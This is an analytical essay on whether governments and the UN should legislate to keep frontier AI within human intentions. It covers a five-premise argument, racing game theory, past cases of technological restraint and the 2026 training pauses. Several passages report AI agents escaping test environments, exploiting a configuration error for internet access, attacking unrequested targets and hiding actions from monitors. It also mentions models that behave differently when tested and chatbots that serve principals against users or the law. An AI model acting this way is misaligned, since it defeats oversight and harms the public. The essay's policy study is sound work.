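# Should governments and the United Nations legislate to keep AI within human intentions?

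## The argument for legislating and the terms it uses

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can cover anything from face recognition to credit scoring, but much of the debate in 2026 concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. A few companies build them, most of them in the United States and China. The American companies OpenAI and Anthropic are among the best known. Frontier models write software, answer research questions and increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on computers with little supervision.

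In September 2026, 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the United Nations (UN) General Assembly, up from close to 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN special envoy for digital and emerging technologies, gave these figures to the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. Gill attributed governments' concern to incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and departed from the goals people had given them.

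The UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026, and two statements made there contain the core of the case for legislation. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that "the horse has already bolted from the stables" and that only a government prepared to regulate and pass laws could curb the concentration of power, according to *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report carried by allAfrica. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said the aim was to ensure that the capacity to manage the technology keeps pace with it, not to stop innovation.

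Neither of them gave a complete argument. Mottley's worry in that passage was power in too few hands, not machines that misbehave. Guterres asked for talks on a shared framework for managing risk, and the hosts' closing statement was a political appeal rather than an agreement, as Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* pointed out. Together with what other advocates of regulation say, though, their remarks yield an argument with five premises:

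1. Nobody can simply halt the development of frontier AI.
2. Without constraint, AI systems will do things that nobody intended.
3. Developers' own restraint is not enough to prevent this.
4. Law can change what developers build and release.
5. Some body has the authority and the means to make such law.

Therefore that body should legislate.

### What each premise would need

Premise 1 depends on the difference between a halt, a pause and a slowdown, which speeches often blur. A halt stops development indefinitely, a pause stops it for a set time or until some condition is met, and a slowdown reduces its pace. Someone can think a slowdown is feasible but a halt is not. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead at full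 speed. The premise is true only if the governments that host the leading developers cannot or will not agree on a halt, or cannot verify that the others are keeping to it.

Mottley's image of the horse fits models already in circulation better than future ones. A government cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied, but next year's training run still needs chips, electricity and a decision to start. Guterres instead said he did not want innovation to stop, which leaves open whether anyone could stop it. The argument works with his claim too, because governments would still have to manage continued development if a halt were possible but unwanted. Guterres also said that the evolution of AI models "cannot go faster than the capacity to control their safety", which, taken literally, would require a slowdown whenever that capacity fell behind.

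The word "intended" makes premise 2 ambiguous. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned the UN Security Council in September that people might use AI to develop biological weapons and that developers might lose control of advanced models. Loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, plainly falls under the premise. The weapons case may not, because a terrorist who obtains a recipe from a model has got what he intended. To cover him, "nobody intended" has to mean something like "the public would not accept", which includes much more than loss of control. On either reading, the premise also needs evidence that ordinary engineering would not remove the problem, since manufacturers fix many product faults because customers complain, without any law requiring it.

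People hold premise 3 for two reasons, which need different support. The first is that a developer that holds back loses ground to competitors that do not. This reason needs evidence that companies' commitments give way under pressure, or that a single unrestrained company is enough to cause the harm. The second reason is legitimacy. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Security Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that protecting the public could not be left to technology companies. This reason would hold even if every company kept its promises. Companies do sometimes show restraint. *How to stop doomscrolling about AI*, a column in Mint, noted that Anthropic said late in 2026 that it was delaying its next model to increase its safety and security. Premise 3 can therefore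 claim only that companies' restraint is insufficient, not that it never occurs.

Premise 4 requires a rule clear enough that a developer can follow it and an inspector can tell when the developer breaks it. The penalty must outweigh what the developer gains from a breach, and a court must be able to reach the developer, or at least its sales or data centres. Speed also matters, because legislatures often take years over a complicated law, and a law about the dangers of one generation of models may come into force two generations later.

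As for premise 5, authority and means often belong to different bodies. Authority is the legal power to bind a developer. Means are staff who can test a model, access to the model and a way to enforce the result. Guterres insisted at Bridgetown that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it is the only place where the whole world is represented. In the same conversation he said that the institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, are "today not adequately equipped". Many states lack the means too. Gill, citing the *World Development Report 2026*, said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. The premise is true if one body has both authority and means, or if several bodies can supply what the others lack.

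Even if all five premises are true, the "should" in the conclusion depends on an unlisted assumption that the law would do more good than harm. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, doubts this for at least some proposals. Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reported that he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation, and that he warned this could look like "moat digging", or building barriers against smaller rivals. The five premises could all be true and the law that passes could still do little except protect incumbents.

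### How developers make a frontier model, and where a law could act

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that together turn an input, such as a sentence, into an output. In the first phase of **training**, the developer's computers run enormous quantities of text and other data through the network. The network predicts each next piece of the data, and a program adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the errors. This occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In a later phase, the developer strengthens the behaviour it wants, for instance by scoring the model's answers or its success at repairing software. Engineers choose the data and the scoring but do not write the resulting behaviour line by line, so they have to find out afterwards how the model behaves.

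A law could act before any of this begins, by requiring a developer to notify an authority of a planned training run or obtain a licence for it. Because a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance, legislators can use a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which legal duties apply. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Legislators can apply the threshold before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, but computation is only a rough guide to danger.

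**Testing** overlaps with training and continues after it. Testers look for capability, which is what a system can do when directed to or when it tries, and for propensity, which is what it tends to do when it could do several things. A model that can break into a bank's network on request has the capability to do so. If it breaks in unasked, because a password it needs for a routine job is stored there, it has the propensity as well. To measure capability, testers try as hard as they can to get the model to succeed and record its best result, though a failure may only mean that they did not try hard enough. They have to infer propensity from how the model acts across many situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in ordinary use.

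The distinction between capability and propensity matters for the wording of a law. A statement on safety testing from the 2023 AI summit in Britain, published by the UK government, called for assessment before and after deployment, including evaluation for potentially harmful capabilities. A demand that AI stay "within human intentions" concerns propensity at least as much as capability, and propensity is harder to test for. A legislator could require either kind of test, and could also require independent evaluation by people who do not answer to the developer. Britain relies on voluntary arrangements for independent evaluation. Anthropic showed the limits of these arrangements in 2026 when it decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, a first for a major model according to Mondaq.

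**Internal use** begins before a model's public release, when the developer's own staff use it for their code and research, sometimes including the research that leads to the next model. A law that applies only to products on sale misses this stage, although a model with internet access can do damage from inside the company. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* recounts how OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. To cover internal use, legislators have to regulate the developer's conduct (its security, monitoring and duty to report accidents) as well as its products.

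**Release** takes two main forms. Usually the model stays on servers that the developer controls or rents, and customers send it requests, so the developer can watch for abuse, alter the model or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run them and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. This difference affects how much some popular proposals could achieve. At Bridgetown, Mottley agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of the sale, which can work for a service that a company supplies from its own servers but not for a copy on somebody's own machine.

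### Four kinds of rule

"Law" in speeches about AI may refer to instruments with very different force.

| Kind of rule | Who makes it | Whom it binds | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A national or state legislature | Those within its jurisdiction | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), under which large developers must publish safety frameworks |
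| EU regulation | The European Parliament and the Council of the EU | People, companies and governments in every member state, without any need for a national statute | The EU AI Act (2024) |
| Treaty | States, by negotiation | Only the states that consent to it | The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, open for signature since 2024 |
| Soft law | Governments, international bodies, standards organisations | Nobody, by its own force | The Bletchley Declaration (2023) |

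The argument's conclusion is about legislation, meaning binding general rules made by a body with authority over those it binds. In practice, these are statutes and EU regulations, which apply to companies directly. The EU AI Act, which Mondaq describes as still the world's most comprehensive AI-specific legislation after its recent amendment, also applies to companies outside the EU that put their models on the EU market. A treaty usually applies to companies indirectly. A state consents to the treaty, then passes or amends a statute to carry it out, and companies must comply with that statute. Developers in a state that has not joined the treaty have no obligations under it.

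Soft law consists of declarations, codes and standards that carry no legal penalty by themselves. For example, in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the signatories resolved to build "respective risk-based policies" while recognising that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. Governments can attach consequences to soft law later. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security, and argued that access to markets should depend on agreement to its principles. Companies can ignore the call today without legal penalty, but it would have statutory force if a legislature made it a condition of sale.

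### Three answers

Those who want a **halt by agreement** reject premise 1, or at least do not treat it as settled. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British Parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI in the UK and to have the country lead an international coalition for a global ban. He also relies on legislation, but disagrees with the argument about what the law should say. He defines the forbidden system by its capability to cause serious damage to the UK's security, regardless of what the system tends to do or what its makers intended.

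A second group accepts the premises and wants **binding rules on continued development**. In September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing British framework "patchy and confused". It asked for an AI-specific law covering development through to use and applying along the supply chain, with an independent oversight body and a statutory footing for the AI Security Institute. China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, similarly told the Security Council that month that technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", as dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reported. He did not say which body should write the law.

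The United States government prefers national discretion and voluntary measures. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He pointed instead to the government's work with developers on testing new models, clearinghouses for security flaws and existing law enforcement powers. In the same month, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign an agreement that The Brussels Times describes as mainly self-regulation. Yet Kratsios left room for national legislation, saying that Americans' representatives would legislate for Americans and that other governments should do the same for their own people. On premise 5, he therefore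 agrees with Mottley that national governments may make the law, and disagrees with anyone who would give that power to a global regulator.

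## Whether AI development can be halted

Premise 1 of the argument, that nobody can simply halt the development of frontier AI, has three possible meanings. A halt may be impossible in principle, because technology advances whatever anyone decides. It may be impossible under present competition, because anyone who stopped would lose to those who continued. Or people could halt development if they wanted to, but the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

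Speakers often conflate whether AI development can be halted with whether it should be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the technology has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Only the first bears on feasibility, while the other two explain why he does not want a halt. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible, so he evidently thinks that his own company could stop.

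What a legislator can do depends on which meaning is right. If technology advanced regardless of decisions, no law could change its pace, which would weaken the case for legislating as well as the case for a halt. If competition is the obstacle, enforcement might remove it. If the obstacle is cost, a parliament can weigh a halt against other policies.

### Technological determinism

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (2024), Eisikovits defines technological determinism as the belief that innovations are unstoppable once people start working on them, and notes that people have said the same of the printing press and the car. The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the idea more carefully in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), calling it the technological completion conjecture. He proposed that humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific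 and technological effort effectively ceases.

The conjecture is plausible because many people in many places are trying different routes to the same capability, so when one group refuses to go on, the others continue. A ban in one country only delays the eventual success. AI seems to fit this description well, because the chips, mathematics and data all have other uses, and engineers would keep improving them even if nobody were trying to build a frontier model.

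However, Bostrom's conjecture gives no date for when a capability will arrive. If a ban delayed a capability from 2030 to 2130, the conjecture would still be true, and several generations would have lived without the danger. Bostrom concluded that people should try to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. This advice assumes that decisions can affect timing.

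Critics of determinism reply that technologies follow from choices, which become invisible once one option has won. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), notes that electric cars had an equal share of the American market in the 1900s. They declined partly because buyers came to see the petrol engine as more masculine and wanted cars for touring. Maas also thinks that directing early money and hardware to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules, may have held back neural networks by decades.

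Eisikovits also cites smartphones, which American school districts began to ban after evidence that they harmed teenagers' mental health. This example is weaker than it looks because the schools restricted only the use of phones, and manufacturers kept developing them. He makes a stronger point when he advises people to notice who calls AI inevitable, since companies that sell it benefit from that belief, though they could still be right. The argument that AI development depends on human choices refutes the claim that nobody could ever stop it, but leaves open whether those who could stop it now have sufficient reason to do so.

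### Competition as a game between two developers

A simple example shows why competition is the more serious obstacle. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race (train more capable models as fast as they can) or restrain themselves (stop). The numbers are in units of whatever the developers value, such as profit or security.

| | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
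| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, which game theorists call a dominant strategy. The same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Exchanging promises does not help, because each developer gains by breaking its promise whether or not the other keeps its own.

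Now suppose that an authority catches and punishes a racing developer with probability q, and that the punishment reduces the developer's payoff by F. The expected payoff from racing is then 5 − qF against a restrained rival and 1 − qF against a racing one. Against a restrained rival, restraint is the better choice if 3 is more than 5 − qF, which requires qF to exceed 2. Against a racing rival, qF only has to exceed 1. Restraint therefore dominates once qF exceeds 2. If the authority catches half of all breaches (q = 0.5), F must exceed 4. If it catches one in ten (q = 0.1), F must exceed 20, which is four times the payoff from racing alone without punishment.

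With a moderate penalty, where qF lies between 1 and 2, a developer does best by racing if its rival holds back and by holding back if its rival races. The penalty would therefore probably stop only one of them and leave the other racing with a clear lead.

The model poses a problem for anyone who rejects a halt because of competition but supports strict law. If a law required developers to withhold their best models or give up a year of progress, they would gain by breaking it for the same reason they gain by racing. The law would work only if qF were large enough, and an authority that could impose such a penalty could also use it to enforce a halt. Premise 1 therefore cannot rest only on the claim that developers will race regardless, because that claim would also make premise 4, that law can change what developers build and release, false.

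The outcome can also change without penalties. The table treats winning the race as a prize, but some people think it would be a disaster. Suppose that if even one developer races, the risk of catastrophe lowers each developer's average payoff by 3. A lone racer now gets 2, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. If the rival races anyway, the developer will also race, because the danger is already there and racing yields −2 while restraint yields −3. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Joint restraint can last without any penalty, but only while each developer is confident that the other is holding back, so both need some way of checking.

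Playing the game repeatedly can also help the two developers hold back. If each would respond to a breach by racing in every later round, that threat keeps both restrained as long as the next round counts for at least half as much as the current one. This solution fails if one round can decide the contest. Developers who believe that AI will soon build better AI with little human help have reason to fear this, because a rival might turn a small lead into a permanent one.

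### Whether lighter rules escape the problem

A law that requires less of developers is easier to enforce, other things being equal, because a developer gains less by breaking it. Suppose a developer gains 0.4 by skipping a required safety test and 2 by breaking a halt. If half of all violations are detected, a penalty just above 0.8 would deter the developer from skipping the test, but the penalty for breaking the halt would have to be above 4.

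Breaches of a lighter rule may be harder to detect, though. Outsiders have some chance of noticing a forbidden training run from the chips and electricity it uses, but a skipped test leaves few traces outside the company's own records. If the authority catches only one skipped test in fifty, the penalty must again exceed 20, the same as for a halt when one breach in ten is caught. A lighter rule therefore avoids the problem only if somebody can see whether developers follow it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, treats embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same access as employees, as the key to verifying any commitment to slow down.

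A national legislature may have no power to punish developers in other countries. For them q is close to zero, and no fine makes up for that. A rule should therefore also be judged by how much of the country's lead it uses up. Amodei writes in his second essay that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to a hostile summary in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on the next one. Even if that delayed the whole programme by 90 days, it would use up between a quarter and a half of a six-to-twelve-month lead, while a halt would eventually use up all of it.

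This gives advocates of legislation a reason to treat a halt and a slowdown differently. But if the delay recurs with every generation of models and Chinese developers do not slow down too, the lead will run out after a few generations.

### Technologies that people held back

Maas, in the Verfassungsblog essay, lists dozens of apparent counterexamples to the claim that nobody gives up a useful technology while rivals might want it. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Japan's Tokugawa shogunate banned firearms for 250 years. Treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because unbuilt technologies leave little trace and later observers assume they would never have worked.

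A list of abandoned projects can also mislead in the other direction. Maas includes nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments dropped over cost and risk, and French hovertrains, which were abandoned because of conflicts of interest within the state elite. Such cases are weak evidence about a technology that works, earns money and attracts a rival. The nuclear weapons programmes are better evidence, because the potential gains were large and the states involved faced real rivals. However, South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under pressure from the United States, on which both depended for their defence. This pressure served as the penalty F. No state has comparable leverage over the United States or China.

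The research group AI Impacts narrowed the search to cases in which someone had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back on ethical grounds or because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from these cases.

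Governments have stopped or slowed the construction of nuclear power plants. Italy banned it after a referendum in 1987, Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, and safety regulation in the United States raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. These restrictions have lasted for decades, and AI Impacts estimates that they cause billions of dollars in losses and thousands of deaths a year. They also slowed the technology's progress, because builders learn to make plants cheaper by building them. But the restrictions were national, and France kept building after Italy stopped. Italy's ban still had some value for Italians worried about an accident in their own country.

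Geoengineering here means reflecting sunlight away from the earth to counter global warming. AI Impacts estimates the possible benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and the cost at about a thousandth of that. Yet nobody has deployed it, and opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments. A taboo among scientists held back research for about three decades after the first proposal in 1974. The taboo ended in 2006, when the editor of a major climate journal took up the subject, and within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. A small scientific community can hold back a technology without legislation, though one prestigious member can end the restraint.

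Molecular biologists stopped deliberately, and for a much shorter time. In July 1974, Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the general moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on that model in 1976. The moratorium lasted about seven months and worked as a pause until people agreed on rules. The scientists who observed it were a fairly small group. Many depended on public grants, and none had already built a large business on the technique.

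Human cloning is another common example. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, lists it with inheritable human gene engineering and advanced biological weapons among the technologies that humanity has chosen not to develop. Nobody is known to have produced a cloned child since scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, and many countries ban it. However, few people want a clone, and cloned animals often die or fall ill, so the bans have not been tested by much demand.

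The other two items on Aguirre's list, human gene editing and biological weapons, count partly against him. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. AI Impacts gives Soviet research on biological weapons as its best example of a government doing in secret what others condemn. The ban on gene editing survived one violation because two edited children do not endanger the rest of humanity. If a single AI system could endanger humanity, a ban on building it would have to prevent every violation.

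Frontier AI also lacks several conditions that made restraint easier with other technologies. Maas concedes that unilateral restraint was more likely when a technology took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff, and had no profitable uses along the way. AI developers sell each generation of models while they work on the next. He also lists control by a single institution and public aversion as helpful conditions that are weaker or absent for AI. Public aversion may have changed the most since he wrote in 2022. In 2024, Aguirre cited polls in which a strong majority opposed building machines more intelligent than people.

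AI Impacts adds that taboos take hold most easily before many people have invested their careers in a field, and AI is long past that stage. Inspectors can recognise a nuclear power plant early in its construction, but they may find it hard to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. Much of the benefit of nuclear power or geoengineering would go to the public, so no company had an overwhelming reason to fight for it, whereas AI companies expect to keep much of what AI earns. AI Impacts regards uncertainty about who would have profited as the main reason to doubt that the cases it studied show strong resistance to temptation.

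The record therefore refutes the claim that technological development is inevitable, but it is weaker evidence against the argument that competition prevents a halt. People have stopped technologies worth trillions of dollars, but usually when the profit was spread widely, the field was young or a powerful state could pressure others to comply.

### The cost of a halt and the case for a narrow ban

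Even a feasible halt might be a mistake. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the medicine, a long halt would leave many people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. Historical cases support the general point that a society can succeed in stopping something and be worse off for it. AI Impacts thinks that the current nuclear safety regime is gravely mistaken and that deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month.

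Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues for an international halt, think governments often regulate too much. They complain about drug approval, housing rules and licences for hair stylists. But in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, they argue that such regulation shows governments can hold technology back, and that it would be absurd to use that power on housing and not on something that could kill everyone.

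The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose would be narrow. Hardly anyone owns dozens of top-end AI chips, so governments could control the large data centres, much as they supervise uranium enrichment, without interfering in most people's lives. Existing chatbots could stay in use, self-driving cars could continue, and medical AI could be exempt if it had proper oversight and did not become too general. Yudkowsky and Soares would also like chips to have built-in off switches that regulators could use in an emergency, though they say these would not solve the problem alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both work, has drafted an international agreement along these lines.

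Aguirre proposes a fixed limit on the computation that anyone may use to train a neural network, another on how fast the network may run, and security features in the hardware to verify both. His reference point is the roughly 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. He believes that systems below the limit could provide nearly all the benefits people want from AI. If he is right, a halt would forgo only the benefits that require systems above the limit.

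The proposal has a weakness that Aguirre partly acknowledges. A developer who starts from an existing model, or uses one to train another, needs considerably less computation than one who starts from scratch. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed. If the computation needed for a given capability halved every year, it would fall to one thirty-second of the original amount after five years, and a fixed limit would permit capabilities it once excluded. Legislators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more and more ordinary data centres under control and make the ban less narrow.

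The uranium comparison is also imperfect, because uranium has few uses and chips have many. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the activities a ban could allow would depend on how well inspectors could verify that nobody was using the chips to develop more capable AI. If inspectors could not verify this well, governments would have to forbid more activities, and more of the chips' benefits would be lost.

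Much of their case rests on the size of the danger. They say that people who think the race unstoppable have not understood that whoever wins it will die with everyone else. In terms of the model, they want governments to see the race as a stag hunt rather than the original game. This could work if the leaders of every capable state came to believe it and were confident that the others did too, since a government that suspects its rival of thinking otherwise still has a reason to race.

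### Pauses, appeals and refusals in 2026

In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused". He compared this to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but noted that no formal agreement obliged AI companies to do the same.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, which the company announced three weeks later. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days. During that time, the company blocked internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, which exposed previously unknown flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes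 frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One weakness would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the patches.

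Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He thought that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He had since changed his mind about speed because AI was beginning to accelerate its own development and because, in the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two of preparation could greatly reduce the risk.

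His plan had three steps. Companies would admit embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. Employees of frontier developers had their own open letter on pacing the frontier. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), links to that letter as a guide to what the phrase means.

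Two rival executives expressed support for the appeal. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied that "Dario is right". Neither had endorsed the full plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Governments were less welcoming. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that President Trump refused to slow down, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China dismissed the appeal as a "Cold War playbook", and the newspaper Global Times saw it as an attempt to curb the country's AI development. Amodei had given the Chinese government some reason for suspicion. He held that no slowdown should allow China to overtake, and he supported restrictions on its access to advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*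 notes. Such restrictions protect the lead that makes it possible to slow down unilaterally without being overtaken, but they also make it harder to persuade China that restraint would be mutual.

Meanwhile, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check the estimate closely because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. If the estimate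 is right, a slowdown would have to cut Anthropic's pace by about half just to return it to that of 2025. The estimate does not show that Amodei ignored his own advice, since most of the year it covers came before his appeal.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed pre-training, the first phase of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also adopted a trial rule requiring a 14-day wait before anyone uses a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay, dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and related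 work, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress on security did not satisfy him by January.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered the same day by proposing evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Earlier in November OpenAI had published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training, and suggested that all developers publish such figures to measure the pace of progress. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, mentions this suggestion alongside OpenAI's release of two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. Google had released four models of its Gemini 4 series since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases do not look like a general slowdown, though they do not prove that either company is training at full speed, since the training may have finished months before.

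These pauses show that AI development can be stopped, since a frontier developer was able to halt a training programme worth a great deal of money, put the time to use and start again. They provide much less evidence about competition between developers. OpenAI stopped for 11 days after a failure in its own security, and its pause ended before Anthropic's delay began, so the two companies never held back at the same time and neither had to trust the other for long.

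Anthropic's six-week delay comes closer to a test, because nothing forced the company to act and its American rivals are only a few months behind. If it led the nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up half that lead. At the doubled pace that METR measured, six weeks also produce about as much progress as twelve did a year earlier. A company may accept a loss of that size once, particularly just after raising $81.3 billion on the stock market, but refuse to do so every year.

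Anthropic tries to stay near the front of AI development so that rivals will copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz doubts that its example mainly slows development, objecting that it also induces rivals to race towards more powerful AI. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field but believes the influence is worth it. In the November essay he also argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and he asked Congress for a waiting period at least four times as long as the one Anthropic had imposed on itself.

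## What it means for AI to stay within human intentions

A law that keeps AI within human intentions has to specify whose intentions count and give courts a way to tell when a system has gone beyond them. Premise 2 of the argument, that AI systems will do things nobody intended unless something constrains them, doesn't address either requirement. A waiting period like the one Amodei wants from Congress would limit how fast developers move, but it would not determine what their systems may do.

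### Whose intention counts

Several parties have intentions for what an AI agent does: the user who instructs it, the developer who trained the model and chose what it should refuse, and often an organisation that deploys it, such as a bank that uses the model to answer its customers. The public also has intentions, which it expresses imperfectly in law. Lawyers call the person for whom an agent acts its principal, and AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it reliably does what its principal wants.

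These intentions can conflict. Suppose a man tells an agent to break into a competitor's customer database and demand a ransom. An agent that complies stays within its user's intentions but breaks criminal law and probably the developer's rules. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues call such agents "AI henchmen" in *Law-Following AI* (2025), because they obey the law only when breaking it would not benefit their principal. Progress on intent alignment makes this problem worse, because an agent that follows its user's intentions more reliably is also more useful for committing crimes.

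A developer's commercial aims can also harm users. A company that earns more the longer people talk to its companion chatbot may train the chatbot to discourage them from leaving. If a lonely teenager gives up sleep and friends to keep talking to it, the product is working as the company intended. In the American case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the plaintiff alleges that a chatbot caused a teenager's suicide. The court declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and gave serious weight to the idea that such speech requires a human who chose to express something (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). The ruling did not decide what the company had intended, but it suggests that a developer who disclaims any intention behind a chatbot's words will find it harder to defend them as free speech.

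The organisation that deploys an AI system can be at fault, and the developer may know nothing about it. If an airline instructs its AI customer service agent to talk passengers out of compensation that the law guarantees them, the agent does what the airline wants but acts against the intentions of both the passengers and the legislature.

At present, the intentions that count are mostly those developers have written down. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that developers train their systems to follow users' instructions, advance the developers' own interests and avoid certain harms. Company documents set out what this means in practice, and outsiders have little say in them.

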